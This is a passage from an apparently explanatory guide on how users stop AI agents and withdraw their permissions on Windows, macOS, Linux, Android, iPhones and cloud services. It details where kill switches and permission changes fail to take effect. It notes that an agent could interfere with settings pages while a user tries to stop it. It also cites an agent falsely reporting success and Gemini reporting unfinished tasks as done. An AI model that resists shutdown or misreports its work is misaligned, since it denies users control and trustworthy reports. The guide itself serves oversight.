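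Shutting down ends every process under every account, so the user does not have to know which ones belong to the agent. It can take a while because the system gives programs time to save their work. If a program doesn't close, Windows and macOS may pause the shutdown until the user responds. The agent may still be working during that time, so it is worth staying until the computer has turned off.

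Cutting the power works even if the kernel has failed or an attacker controls it, because no software has to run. The user can unplug a desktop computer. An unplugged laptop keeps running on its battery, but holding down the power button for about ten seconds turns most models off.

Cutting the power can lose whatever the computer was writing at that moment. Modern file systems keep a journal, a record of changes in progress, which lets them repair their own structure afterward. The journal does not repair the agent's task, and Li and colleagues found no equivalent in agents. If the agent had moved 140 of 300 photographs, the file system will be sound but the photographs will be in two places. The user has to check the files or the saved session to see how far the agent got.

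Some desktop computers start automatically when the power returns, and any startup entry will then start the agent before the user has signed in. On Windows and macOS, the user can start the computer in safe mode, which doesn't load login items or most other optional software. The agent should then stay off while the user removes its startup entries and schedules. Afterwards, the user can restart normally.

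## Withdrawing permissions on desktop computers

An agent keeps its permissions after a user ends its processes and removes its startup entries, so a user who no longer trusts the agent with them has to withdraw them separately. Turning off a permission in the settings may not be enough, because many systems check permissions only when a program opens a resource and let the program keep using what it already has open.

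### A file opened before the change

Suppose an agent running under its own account on a Linux computer is summarising a family's finances from a shared folder. It opens a large file, statements.csv, for reading. The kernel checks that the file's permissions allow this account to read it, then gives the process a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The agent uses that number for every later read, and the kernel normally does not check the file's permissions again.

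At 10:01 the user notices something odd and withdraws the agent's access to the whole folder.

| Time | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opens statements.csv | Allowed |
| 10:02 | Reads more of statements.csv, which is still open | Allowed |
| 10:03 | Tries to open taxes.csv in the same folder | Refused |
| 10:04 | Closes statements.csv and tries to open it again | Refused |

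The agent could still read the bank statements for as long as it kept that file open. Someone who tested the change with taxes.csv would miss this, because they would see a refusal and reasonably think that the agent had lost access to the folder.

The descriptor carries only the rights the agent asked for at 10:00, so the agent can't use it to write to the file. But a child process, such as a script, can inherit the descriptor and may keep the file open after the harness has ended. Withdrawing the permission also doesn't recover what the agent has already read. If the model runs on a company's server, the agent has probably sent some of the statements there in a prompt.

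Operating systems work this way partly for speed, and partly because a program that lost access to a file while saving it could leave the file damaged. This compromises on Anderson's second requirement, that the system must always invoke the check, because the kernel checks each read only against the decision it made when the agent opened the file.

### When each system applies a change

Windows gives a program a handle instead of a descriptor, and the handle likewise keeps the rights that Windows granted at opening. Other kinds of permission follow different rules:

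| System | What the user changes | When the change takes effect | What a running agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, macOS, Linux | Permissions on a file or folder | The next time a program opens the file | Files it already has open |
| Windows, Linux | Membership of a group that has access | The next time the account signs in | The group's access |
| Windows | A rule that blocks a program | The next time the program starts | Everything |
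| macOS | Accessibility, which lets a program control other apps | At once, in one developer's test | Its other permissions |
| macOS | Folder access, Full Disk Access or screen recording | For certain only after the program quits | Possibly all of it |
| Linux | File access of an app installed through Flatpak, which puts apps in sandboxes | The next time the app starts | Everything |

If the agent's account has access to the family folder through a group called "household", removing the account from that group does not affect the agent's current session. To stop access immediately, the user has to end the session or change the permissions on the folder itself.

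Linux can be stricter when it runs SELinux, an extra set of kernel rules that some distributions turn on. If the rules or a file's label change after a program opens the file, SELinux checks the program's access again when it next reads the file. Most people never write such rules for an agent, so the agent will usually keep access to files it already has open.

The evidence on the Accessibility permission is mixed and comes from developers who tried the macOS 27 betas. In the Apple developer forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, one developer reports that a process lost the permission when the user switched it off and regained it when the user switched it back on. Another found that in beta 5, switching the permission back on did not restore it. The program's own check indicated that it had access, but its attempts to control other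 apps silently failed. An Apple engineer replied that the company was still fixing bugs in this area. The beta 5 failure would not hinder anyone trying to stop an agent, but it shows that a program's check of its own permissions can be wrong.

For several other privacy settings, macOS offers to quit and reopen the program after a change. The user should accept the offer, or quit the program by hand, before relying on the new setting.

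### The Mac permissions that matter most to agents

On a Mac, a program must pass two separate checks to open a private file: ordinary file permissions, which depend on the account, and the privacy system, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which depends on the app. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), the privacy rules also apply to command-line tools, and even the broadest privacy permission cannot override ordinary file permissions. An agent running under a separate account therefore can't read the user's private files, even if the user grants it too much access in the privacy settings.

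Four of the privacy permissions matter most for agents:

| Permission | What it lets an agent do | What the agent may still have after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Press buttons and type in other apps | Files, the shell and its online tokens |
| Screen recording | See what other apps show on the screen | Pictures it has already taken |
| Automation | Send commands to a particular app, such as Mail | Control of other apps that the user approved separately |
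| Full Disk Access | Read mail, messages, browsing history and other protected data | Folders that the user approved separately, and copies it has made |

These permissions overlap. An agent that loses Full Disk Access can no longer open the files where Mail stores its messages, but if it still has permission to control Mail, it can read the messages through the app. To keep an agent away from email, the user has to withdraw both permissions and revoke any token the agent has for the mailbox.

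The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) tested macOS 26.4 and found that the permissions for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders control reading. It reports control over both reading and writing only for network drives and for external drives connected after startup. An agent that has lost access to Documents may therefore still be able to put new files there.

### Access that the settings do not show

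The privacy settings can also be wrong about what an app can reach. When a user picks a folder in an app's Open dialog, macOS treats the choice as consent and lifts the restriction on that folder for that app, but doesn't record this in the list of permissions. Howard Oakley, who writes the blog The Eclectic Light Company, found that an app can have unrestricted access to a protected folder while the settings show it as blocked (quoted in Tsai, *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*).

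This could easily happen with an agent's desktop app. If someone chose the Documents folder for a task and later switched off the app's access to Documents, the app might keep that access. daily.dev's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security*, a summary of Oakley's article, reports that the only reliable remedy is to reset the app's permissions with the tccutil command and restart the Mac.

Tsai (2026), a Mac developer whose customers regularly run into trouble with these lists, says in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that even the reset commands often do not work. Some customers have had to switch off System Integrity Protection, which stops even administrators from changing core parts of macOS, and a few have had to reinstall the system. Customers whose lists work have no reason to write to him, so his account doesn't show how common the problem is. An easier way to keep an agent out of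 a folder is to run it under a separate account and never share the folder with that account.

### Whose permission an agent uses

Claude Code and similar agents often run inside a terminal app. macOS generally attributes their privacy requests to the terminal, because it is the app responsible for the process. If the user has given Full Disk Access to Terminal, every agent that runs there can use it, and the settings list Terminal but not the agents.

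The user therefore has to withdraw Terminal's access to withdraw the agent's, which also affects the user's own commands. The change applies only to Terminal. If the user later starts the same agent from a code editor's terminal panel, the agent has the editor's permissions. A fairly easy solution is to install a second terminal app, give it no special permissions and use it only for agents.

A background agent usually doesn't run under a terminal, so macOS may list its permissions under the program that runs its code, such as Node. If a user grants Node a permission for one agent, unrelated scripts that run the same way can use it too.

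On Windows and Linux, ordinary file permissions depend on the account, so it makes no difference which terminal the agent runs in, unless the user opened that terminal as an administrator. An agent started in an administrator terminal also has administrator rights, and the practical way to remove them is to end the agent.

Companies that manage their employees' Macs used to be able to grant a program the Accessibility permission without asking the employee. According to documentation quoted by an Apple engineer in the forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, macOS 27 removes this ability. The engineer wrote in the other thread, "We really want the user to be in control here." Administrators fairly objected that employees could now switch off security software that needs the permission, but the same switch lets an employee take control of the screen away from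 an AI agent that the company installed.

According to a later post in that thread, during testing of the new arrangement a company's settings took effect again and employees could withdraw permission from ordinary apps, but not from a command-line program, whose permission was locked on. The developer who noticed this thought it was a bug. The locked permission would matter for agents because many are command-line programs.

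### What Apple changed in 2026

Apple changed these permissions several times in 2026, partly because of agents. Some changes are in the released version of macOS 27, and others were still in testing in early December.

| Date | Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June | Apps can no longer access the user's permission database directly | Released in macOS 27 on 14 September |
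| By August | macOS refuses access to other developers' app data without asking the user | Released in macOS 27 |
| August | "Device Control and Data Access" prompts | Released in macOS 27; the next version splits the permission in two |
| 2 October | Apple warns about agents with Full Disk Access | Announcement |
| 16 November | Two permissions replace the combined one, and users can choose particular folders and apps | macOS 27.3 beta 2 |
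| Early December | Apps can ask for particular private folders | macOS 27.3 beta 3 |

The most important change for withdrawal is to the permission database, the file where macOS records the user's privacy choices. Previously, an app with Full Disk Access could alter this file. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a description of the file's new location in macOS 27 (Golden Gate), where such an app can no longer change it. This brings the privacy system closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof. The protection depends on System Integrity Protection, so a user who turns that off to repair a broken permission list should turn it back on before starting an agent.

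The limit on access to other developers' app data replaced a prompt that had existed since macOS 15. According to the release note quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS denies this access by default, and users can manage it in the Privacy & Security settings. A tired user can therefore no longer grant it to an agent by clicking "Allow" in a prompt. However, the refusal may look like a missing file to the program, so an agent could wrongly report that the data does not exist. Apps from the same developer can still share data.

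macOS 27 also protects the support folders of some apps that store their data elsewhere, but unevenly. The researcher whom Tsai quotes found Firefox's profile folder closed to Terminal, while the folder of a password manager next to it was open. The protection covers only apps on a list that Apple maintains.

The "Device Control and Data Access" permission appeared late in macOS 27 testing. dmccluskey (2026), in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, asked about the new prompts on 13 August on a forum for people who manage Macs. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports that Apple's wording for the permission in macOS 27.2 covers sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. A single switch controlled all of this, so a user could withdraw everything quickly but could not withdraw only one part.

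Apple's warning followed on 2 October. *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that the company planned to require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access, because of the dangers of AI agents. Apple also described Full Disk Access as a feature for backup apps. Voorhees called that nonsense, noting that the apps with this access on his own Mac included launchers, a news reader and a football game, but he thought Apple's concern about agents was well founded. His list also gives other users a good reason to check which apps have this access on their Macs.

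### Finer permissions in macOS 27.3

The second beta of macOS 27.3 splits the combined permission into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for programs that automate other apps. Under the override, the user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's list of the other additions, which include an option to make an app ask every time and an indicator that appears while one app controls another. The indicator helps a user tell whether an agent is still working, but it covers only control through this permission.

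Full Disk Access has become harder to grant. The default button now lets the user choose particular folders. To give an app full access, the user has to confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password. Users still cannot grant read-only access, an option Tsai would like. It would suit agents well, since many tasks only require reading.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that Apple's new Mac permission controls apply only to new requests. An agent that received Full Disk Access before the update keeps it, and the user never sees the new choices. To narrow that access, the user has to remove the old permission and grant access again.

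In beta 2, apps could not specify which folders they needed, so users had to find out from the developer. Beta 3 lets apps request specific sensitive folders through a feature called Private Folders, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026). *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the prompt also shows how many emails or messages the app could access. People probably learn more from a figure such as 40,000 emails than from the words "Full Disk Access".

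Some developers dislike the extra steps. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, and that Apple had responded with new ones. The prompts get in the way even on a Mac he has with no data to protect. They add little protection on a spare computer like his, but most people run agents on the computer that holds their email, where a few more clicks seem reasonable.

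In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, Viticci (2026) expects the finer choices to make people more willing to try agents from companies they don't fully trust. He also notes that Apple's assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access without going through the same prompts or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. Users therefore can't withdraw its access there the way they can with a competitor's agent.

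### Folder access and signatures on Windows

A Windows agent that uses Microsoft's agent accounts has its own setting for the six personal folders, and the user can change it to "never allow". According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), ordinary Windows file permissions enforce the agent's limits. If so, as with other file permissions, an agent that already has a document open may keep access to it until its session ends.

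The setting does not cover everything the agent can reach. If the user shared another folder with the agent's account, they have to remove the account from the permissions list in that folder's properties. Many other agents run under the user's own account, so Windows has no separate file permissions for them that the user could withdraw. The user can end such an agent or move it to its own account, but cannot take away its access to one ordinary folder without losing that access too.

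Microsoft also requires agents that use these features to carry a digital signature from a trusted source. A signature identifies the publisher and shows whether anyone has altered the program since it was signed. Microsoft states in its announcement that signing "can be revoked and blocked if needed", but does not say how quickly this would take effect.

Revoking a signature is appropriate when an agent turns out to be malicious or someone has stolen a publisher's signing key. Revocation can affect everyone who uses the publisher's programs, so a single user wouldn't use it for a minor problem such as misfiled photos. A company can block an agent on its own computers with App Control for Business, a Windows feature that allows only approved programs to run. A home user can uninstall the agent or have an administrator turn off the agent feature.

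Windows checks whether a program is allowed to run when it loads the program's code, so blocking an agent keeps it from starting again but doesn't reliably stop a copy that is already running. Tools that are separate from the agent, such as MCP servers, also need attention. Windows has a registry of these servers and by default offers agents only those that are properly packaged and signed. Developers can relax this rule for testing, and anyone who has done so should restore it before using an agent for ordinary work.

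### Which to do first

When an agent is doing damage, the user should end its processes before changing any permissions. Ending a process closes all its files and connections, including those it opened under a permission the user is about to withdraw. It is also quicker, because the permissions may be on four or five different settings pages.

Apple says an app with the full System & App Protection Override can control a Mac's settings, which is another reason to stop such an agent before trying to change its permissions in those settings.

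After ending the agent's processes, the user should withdraw its permissions before anything can start it again, and then restart the computer. If a supervisor keeps restarting the agent, the user can withdraw the permissions while the agent is paused, so that any replacement starts without them.

Withdrawing a permission before quitting the agent makes sense when the user wants the agent to continue with less access. For example, an agent that sorts downloads may have received access to Documents for an earlier task and no longer need it. The user can turn off access to that folder, let the agent finish what it is doing, and then quit and reopen it. If the agent runs in a terminal, the user must also quit the terminal app, because closing its window may leave the app running with its old access.

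## Stopping agents and withdrawing permissions on phones

Every app on a phone has a boundary around it from the start, whereas a desktop user has to set one up for an agent. Android gives each app its own user ID in the kernel, much like the separate account a careful desktop user creates for an agent. The system can therefore find and end all of an app's processes without the user picking them out of a list.

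iPhones do this differently. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that downloaded apps all run under one account with few rights, called "mobile", and that a sandbox around each app keeps them apart. An app has its own folder and cannot read other apps' files or change the system. Its special rights, such as access to iCloud, are part of its signed code, so it cannot add to them later.

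Both systems also prompt the user for sensitive permissions while an app is in use, and restrict what the app can do in the background. An agent that stayed inside its own app would be easy to stop. But people want agents that order food or answer messages in other apps, and those agents need access outside their sandbox. Most of the difficult cases on phones come from these exceptions to sandboxing.

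### Withdrawing a permission on Android

Up to Android 5.1, installing an app granted it every permission it listed. From Android 6.0, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, an app has to ask for sensitive permissions while it is running, and the user can withdraw them later in the settings. Since Android 11, an app can no longer bring up the prompt for a permission the user has refused twice, which helps against an agent that keeps asking until its user gives in.

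Android 11 also added the choice "Only this time" for location, the microphone and the camera. An app granted access this way keeps it while the app is on the screen and for a short time after the user leaves. If the app has started a foreground service, which is background work that normally shows a notification, it keeps access until that service stops. A voice agent could therefore keep using the microphone for as long as its service runs.

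When the user withdraws a permission, Android ends the app's process, which also closes the app's open files. A desktop agent, by contrast, can often keep reading a file that it opened before the permission was withdrawn. The Android app's scheduled jobs remain in place, however, and can start the app again, though it will still lack the permission.

These permissions cover only part of what an agent does. Standard Android does not ask the user before an app connects to the internet, so an agent that can no longer use the camera or location can still reach its model and any online account it has a token for.

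Android 11 and later also withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't used for a few months. Google's *App hibernation* says that phones with Android 6 to 10 and Google Play services got the same feature from December 2021. Android 12 also puts unused apps into hibernation, which stops them from running background jobs or receiving push notifications. When the user opens a hibernated app again, it doesn't get its permissions back, and it has to set up its old jobs again.

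Hibernation is useful for an agent that somebody tried once and left on the phone. It is less likely to affect an agent that is still active, because Android counts an app as used if another app calls on it, even when the user never opens it. Apps in a work profile are exempt. Any other app can ask the user to turn off hibernation for it, and that request is plausible for an agent meant to work unattended.

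### Swipe, Stop and Force stop

Android has several ways to close an app, and they differ mostly in what can start it again.

| Action | What ends | What can start the app again |
|---|---|---|
| Swiping the app out of the recent apps | Its screens, though a foreground service may continue | Its jobs, alarms and notifications |
| Stop, in the list of active apps (Android 13 and later) | The whole app, including its foreground service | Its scheduled jobs and alarms |
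| Force stop (as it works from Android 15) | The whole app, with its jobs, alarms and pending intents | The user, by opening the app or using it from another app |
| Locking the private space (Android 15 and later) | Every app in the private space | Unlocking the space |

The list of active apps in the notification drawer shows apps that are running a foreground service. Google's *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services* states that Stop removes the app from memory but leaves its scheduled jobs and alarms in place. An agent scheduled to check the mail every hour would therefore restart within an hour. According to Google's *Foreground Services (FGS) Task Manager*, the app gets no notice of the stop, so it can't delay being stopped. Android also alerts the user when an app's service has run for at least 20 hours out of 24, as an always-on agent's would.

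Users can force-stop an app from its information page or, on some phones, from the menu that opens when they hold a finger on its icon. A force-stopped app runs no jobs or alerts in the background, according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code and guidance for phone makers. Google always intended the app to stay stopped until the user chose to use it again, but its *Behavior changes* reports that the system has fully enforced this only since Android 15.

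Android 15 also cancels the app's pending intents, which are actions that an app prepares and hands to the system or another app to trigger later. Cancelling them removes one way an agent's work could continue after the agent is stopped. It also turns the app's widgets grey.

A user can easily undo a Force stop by accident. Sharing a photo to the app is enough to take it out of the stopped state. Android then sends the app the same message that apps get after the phone starts up, and the app can use this to restore its pending intents and schedules. Opening the agent to check whether it is off also takes it out of the stopped state. It is better to withdraw the agent's permissions first, and to turn on airplane mode before opening it to delete a schedule.

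Force stop leaves the app's permissions, saved files and tokens in place. Uninstalling the app removes its permissions and private files from the phone but does not cancel its tokens.

A less obvious way to stop an agent is to install it in Android's private space, a separate area for sensitive apps with its own lock. When the user locks the space, Android stops the agent and every other app inside, including their background work. The agent can't send notifications while the space is locked, so the private space is a poor place for an assistant that should always be available, but quite a good one for an agent that its owner wants to run only under supervision.

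### Closing an app on an iPhone

By default, iOS suspends an app shortly after the user leaves it, and a suspended app runs no code, according to an Apple engineer's guide to background work. The guide was posted under *Background Tasks* on the Apple Developer Forums and revised in January 2026, when iOS 26 was current. It explains that an app has no general way to run continuously, at a set time or at guaranteed intervals. An ordinary iPhone app therefore cannot check for work every half hour, as OpenClaw does.

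iOS allows apps only limited work in the background. A company's server can wake its app briefly with a silent notification, and iOS may let an app run for longer, typically overnight. In iOS 26, an app can also finish a task that the user started before leaving it, while the system shows the progress. Because of these limits, the part of an iPhone agent that runs continuously usually has to be on a server.

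On an iPhone, the user closes an app completely by opening the app switcher and swiping the app up. iOS ends the app and sets a flag that prevents the system from launching it in the background until the user opens it again. This is close to what Force stop does on Android. The same gesture on an Android phone does much less, so a user who has moved from an iPhone can't rely on it to stop an agent.

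The flag has exceptions too. The engineer writes that iOS sometimes ignores it, in circumstances that Apple has not documented and that have changed over time. In October 2025, a developer on the same forum reported that a scheduled background task had run after the user closed the app. Apple's *Switch apps on your iPhone, iPad, or iPod touch* says only that a closed app "might not be able to run" before the user opens it.

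The forum thread *Unable to receive HealthKit updates when app is force-quit* describes one exception. A developer wanted a fitness app to keep collecting step counts after its user had closed it. The reply was that no documented method can override the user's choice, but that a notification can still run a small extension of the app, with little memory and time. An agent's developer could do the same. Turning off the app's notifications should prevent this, and deleting the app certainly does.

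Changing an iPhone app's privacy settings also ends the app if it is running. One developer's app was recording sound in the background when the user changed its access to photos. The recording stopped, and the developer thought the app had crashed. In *App crashes when changing privacy settings*, an Apple engineer explained that users expect a change in the settings to work immediately. Ending the app ensures that it does, even for files the app already has open, but interrupts whatever the app was doing.

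This behaviour is long-standing. A 2026 thread, *watchOS Motion & Fitness authorization kills foreground iOS companion app*, describes how changing a permission on an Apple Watch ended the matching iPhone app while it was on the screen. A reply suggested that this was probably deliberate. It is convenient for someone with a misbehaving agent, because one switch both withdraws the permission and ends the app. The user should still swipe the app away, because only that gesture is known to set the flag that prevents background launches.

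### Permissions that reach outside the sandbox

Downloaded Android agents that operate other apps often do so through an accessibility service, which can read what those apps show and press their buttons. Android offers these services for people who cannot use a touchscreen in the usual way.

Users turn on an app's accessibility service in the accessibility settings, and the service does not appear among the app's ordinary permissions. Someone who withdraws access to the camera, microphone and contacts may therefore leave the most powerful permission in place. Turning the service off ends the agent's control of other apps but does not necessarily stop the agent. Force-stopping the app does both, because Android also turns off the app's accessibility services.

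An agent with this kind of control could also press buttons on the settings pages and interfere with a user trying to switch it off. The user can avoid this by starting the phone in safe mode, which does not load downloaded apps. iPhones do not give downloaded apps this kind of control, so they do not have this type of agent or this problem.

Screen capture lets an agent see other apps but not control them. On phones with Android 15 QPR1, an interim update, a large marker in the status bar shows that an app is capturing the screen, and the user can tap it to stop the capture. The capture also ends when the phone locks, so pressing the power button is the quickest way to stop it. Android 15 hides password entry during screen sharing and prevents most apps from reading one-time codes in notifications. But an agent that also has an accessibility service can still read the text on the screen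 after the capture ends.

Device-administrator rights are a greater obstacle to stopping an agent. They let an app enforce rules on the phone, such as a minimum password length, and Android does not let the user force-stop an app that holds them. Ji's change to Android 13's source code, *Hide the stop button for the device admin app*, also removed the Stop button for these apps from the list of active apps. The user has to deactivate the rights in the security settings before stopping the app. A personal assistant has no obvious need for these rights, so it is best to refuse a request for them.

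On a phone that an employer manages, the user may be unable to stop an agent. Google's *Role-based app privileges* lists roles that administrators can give to an app, such as one for security software, and one of the privileges prevents users from force-stopping the app. This makes sense for a virus scanner. If a company gave such a role to an agent, its employees would have to switch off the phone or ask an administrator to stop the agent.

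A pre-release description in Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* says that with iOS 27, administrators can block chosen apps from opening on supervised iPhones, meaning those under an organisation's full control. The rule applies when an app is launched, so an agent that is already open may also need to be closed. They can also combine an app's permission requests into one prompt, with "Allow" as the default button. An employee who wants to decide on each permission separately has to choose "Not Now".

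### Assistants that come with the phone

Built-in assistants can do things that downloaded apps can't, and users stop them through controls that the assistants' makers provide. In February 2026, Google (2026) announced that its assistant Gemini would operate selected food, grocery and ride apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, at first in the United States and Korea. Gemini operates the apps through their screens, so developers do not have to add anything. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes Google's plans to bring this automation to more apps, and its wider set of Gemini features to watches, cars and laptops.

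According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone on the user's phone. The user can keep using the main screen and can tap "View progress" to watch the task. Closing the chat does not stop the task. To end it, the user taps "Stop task" in the notification, or taps "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat.

Gemini has no simple pause button. The closest option is "Take control", which lets the user carry out some steps by hand in the same virtual phone. Gemini is also designed to hand over control on its own for entering passwords and payment details and for completing a purchase.

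"Stop task" is a control in the harness, so it depends on Google's software working properly. Google's instructions do not cover what Force stop does to a task that is under way. According to them, the permission to operate other apps belongs to the Google app, which suggests that force-stopping the Gemini app alone may not be enough. A cautious user would tap "Stop task" first and then set screen automation to "Do not allow". The other settings are "Always allow" and "Ask every time", and the latter seems better for ordinary use.

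Turning off screen automation does not affect Gemini's Connected Apps, the services it can reach without using their screens. When a task can go through a connected app, Gemini uses the connected app first. Someone who wants to keep Gemini away from a service therefore needs to check both the screen automation and Connected Apps settings.

Samsung makes the Galaxy S26, but Google develops the Gemini agent that runs on it. Android Central's *Google just gave Gemini the power to control apps* reports that the phone shows the same two buttons, "Stop task" and "Take control". But phone makers decide how some of Android's underlying controls work. The Android Open Source Project lets them alter the list of active apps, and it requires them to leave out the Stop button for core apps such as the phone dialler and the camera. It also forbids them to preinstall apps with sensitive permissions already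 granted, unless they go through an exception process. An assistant that a maker treats as part of the system could therefore be harder to stop than a downloaded one.

Users usually can't uninstall a preinstalled assistant, but many of these apps have a "Disable" button that keeps them from running until the user enables them again. The maker can choose not to offer this button. Choosing another default assistant does less, because it changes which app the power button opens but may leave the old assistant's permissions unchanged.

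Apple released its new Siri AI with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). In other apps, Siri can use only App Actions, which are tools that an app's developer chooses to offer, while Gemini may press any button on the screen. App Actions can, for example, send all of today's photos to a friend or move a meeting, according to the news site MacRumors. Limiting Siri to these tools reduces the harm from a mistake, but many such actions finish in a moment, and a user who notices that photos are going to the wrong person will probably be too late to stop them.

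Public guidance on Siri AI covers how to turn it off more thoroughly than how to interrupt it partway through an action. According to *How to turn off Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features* (Hardy, 2026), users can switch it off in iOS 27. They can't delete it like a downloaded app, because it is part of the system.

### Force stop in the middle of a purchase

A downloaded agent is using an accessibility service to order groceries in a supermarket's app. It has put twelve items in the basket and is filling in the checkout page when the user sees that the delivery address is wrong and presses Force stop on the agent.

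Stopping the agent ends its processes, scheduled jobs and accessibility service. The agent will not press another button, even if a remote model is still producing its next step. The supermarket's app has its own processes, so it stays open at the checkout page with everything the agent has entered.

What the supermarket's server has depends on when the user pressed the button:

| Moment of the Force stop | What the supermarket's server may have |
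|---|---|
| The agent is looking for products | A record of the searches |
| The basket is full | The basket, if the shop stores it online |
| The agent is filling in the checkout page | The basket, and perhaps a reserved delivery time |
| The agent has just pressed the order button | Possibly an order, even though the phone shows no confirmation |
| The confirmation is on the screen | An order and a charge to the user's card |

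Once the agent has pressed the order button, stopping it makes no difference, because the supermarket's app is already sending the order. Force-stopping that app too might prevent the order from leaving the phone, but if the server already has the order, this only closes the screen where the confirmation would have appeared. Airplane mode can also help only before the order reaches the server, but it is quicker to reach than Force stop and disconnects both apps at once, provided that Wi-Fi goes off too.

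In either case, the user should next open the supermarket's app by hand and check its list of orders. If the order is there, the user can cancel it through the supermarket but not through Android. Placing a corrected order before checking could mean paying twice.

This situation should be rarer with Gemini because, according to 9to5Google, it prompts the user to open the app and tap the buy button. Google warns that the items may still be in the basket if the user stops the task before that point. The user could then easily buy them along with the next order. Google also lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes, and holds the user responsible for it.

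### What researchers have tested

No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly or reliably a user can stop a phone agent. The closest studies involve interrupting agents in other ways.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that use websites. The researchers recorded an agent doing a task, replayed the recording up to a chosen fraction of its length, and then added a new message from the user. The test shows how well an agent adapts to changed instructions, which is relevant to a user who wants to correct an order but not to one who wants the agent to stop pressing buttons.

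*D-GARA* (2025) tested agents on Android with five kinds of disturbance: battery or overheating warnings, network loss, app crashes, permission prompts, and pop-ups such as update notices. All of these come from the phone or its apps, not from a user trying to stop the agent.

*AndroidReality* (2026) describes a case more relevant to pausing. The researchers asked an agent running on the model GUI-Owl-7B to set the screen to full brightness, and a message notification appeared partway through. The agent dismissed the notification, ended up back on the home screen, and reported success without changing the brightness. When the researchers added a component that compared the screen with the task, the agent detected the problem and completed the task.

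Taking control of a task and handing it back changes the screen in a similar way, so a phone agent might make the same mistake after a pause. This is one example with one fairly small model, and Gemini may well do better. However, Google warns that Gemini can report a task as done when it is not. After interrupting an agent, the user should check the app where it was working rather than rely on its closing message.

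## Stopping agents that run partly or wholly in the cloud

Force stop ends an agent's processes on a phone, but some agents have hardly any processes there. If the harness runs on a company's server, the app only shows the user what the agent is doing, and the agent keeps running after the app is closed. To stop an agent, the user needs to know where the harness and the model are running, and many products don't make this obvious.

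### Four arrangements

| Where the parts run | Who can stop the agent | What cutting the device's network does | What the device owner can verify | What may continue after the owner has ended everything on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and model on the device | The device owner | Online services become unreachable, but work on local files goes on | That every process has ended | Jobs already handed to other systems |
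| Harness on the device, model on a server | The device owner or the model's provider | The harness gets no next step, but commands already running go on | That every local process has ended | The same jobs, and perhaps a reply on the server that no program will act on |
| Harness on a server, controlling the device | The company running the harness, or the user through its controls; the device owner can only end the control of the device | The agent loses the device | That the connecting program has ended and left nothing running | The agent, with any other tools and accounts it has |
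| Everything on servers | The company running the service, or the user through its controls | Nothing, except that the user can no longer watch | Only what the service reports and what changes in the user's accounts | The whole agent |

If a user switches off the computer's Wi-Fi because they are worried about an agent, a fully local agent can't reach the mailbox but keeps renaming and deleting files. Some of its online actions may only be delayed. When the connection returns, the mail program can send messages waiting in its outbox, and a synchronised folder will pass on every deletion to the user's other devices. Before reconnecting, the user should end the agent, empty the outbox and pause synchronisation.

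If only the model is remote, disconnecting the device from the network makes the harness's next prompt fail with an error. The harness may retry for several minutes, or switch to a second model if the user has set one up. Any script it has already started runs to the end. The harness may resume the task when the Wi-Fi comes back, so disconnecting works as a rough pause.

A remote agent controls a computer through a local program, such as a browser extension or a remote-desktop tool. If the computer is disconnected from the network, the agent can't click or type on it. But the agent can still use the user's mailbox or cloud storage, which it reaches from its own server, and it may regain control of the computer as soon as the local program reconnects. The user has to end that program, prevent it from restarting, and look for any commands it left running.

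When an agent runs entirely on servers, switching off the device's Wi-Fi makes matters slightly worse because it cuts the user off from the service's stop control. It is better to stay online and use that control.

Some people run an agent such as OpenClaw on a rented server. The harness is remote, but they can switch the server off from the hosting company's control page. They depend on the company to shut the server down and to report truthfully that it is off. Users of an agent sold as a finished service don't get that control page.

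A simple test can show where the harness runs. The user gives the agent a long, harmless task, disconnects the computer, and follows the task from a phone on mobile data. If new steps keep appearing, the harness is on a server. The test is worth running before giving the agent access to anything important, and again after a big update, since a vendor can move work from the device to its own servers.

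### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt a running agent, and argues that no halt at any one of them stops the whole.

| Place | What a halt there does | How work may go on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model issues no new instructions | The harness may still carry out earlier ones | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The harness may retry, use another tool or find another route | Whoever set up the agent |
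| The server running the harness | The harness ends | It can start again on another server | Whoever set up the agent, or the cloud company |
| The servers running the model | The model answers no requests | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already issued | The model's provider |
| The processors under the model | The model has nothing to run on | Today's export controls govern who may acquire such chips, not who may run them | The chip maker or a regulator |
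| The power supply | The equipment stops | Messages, orders and changed records remain | The electricity company or data centre |

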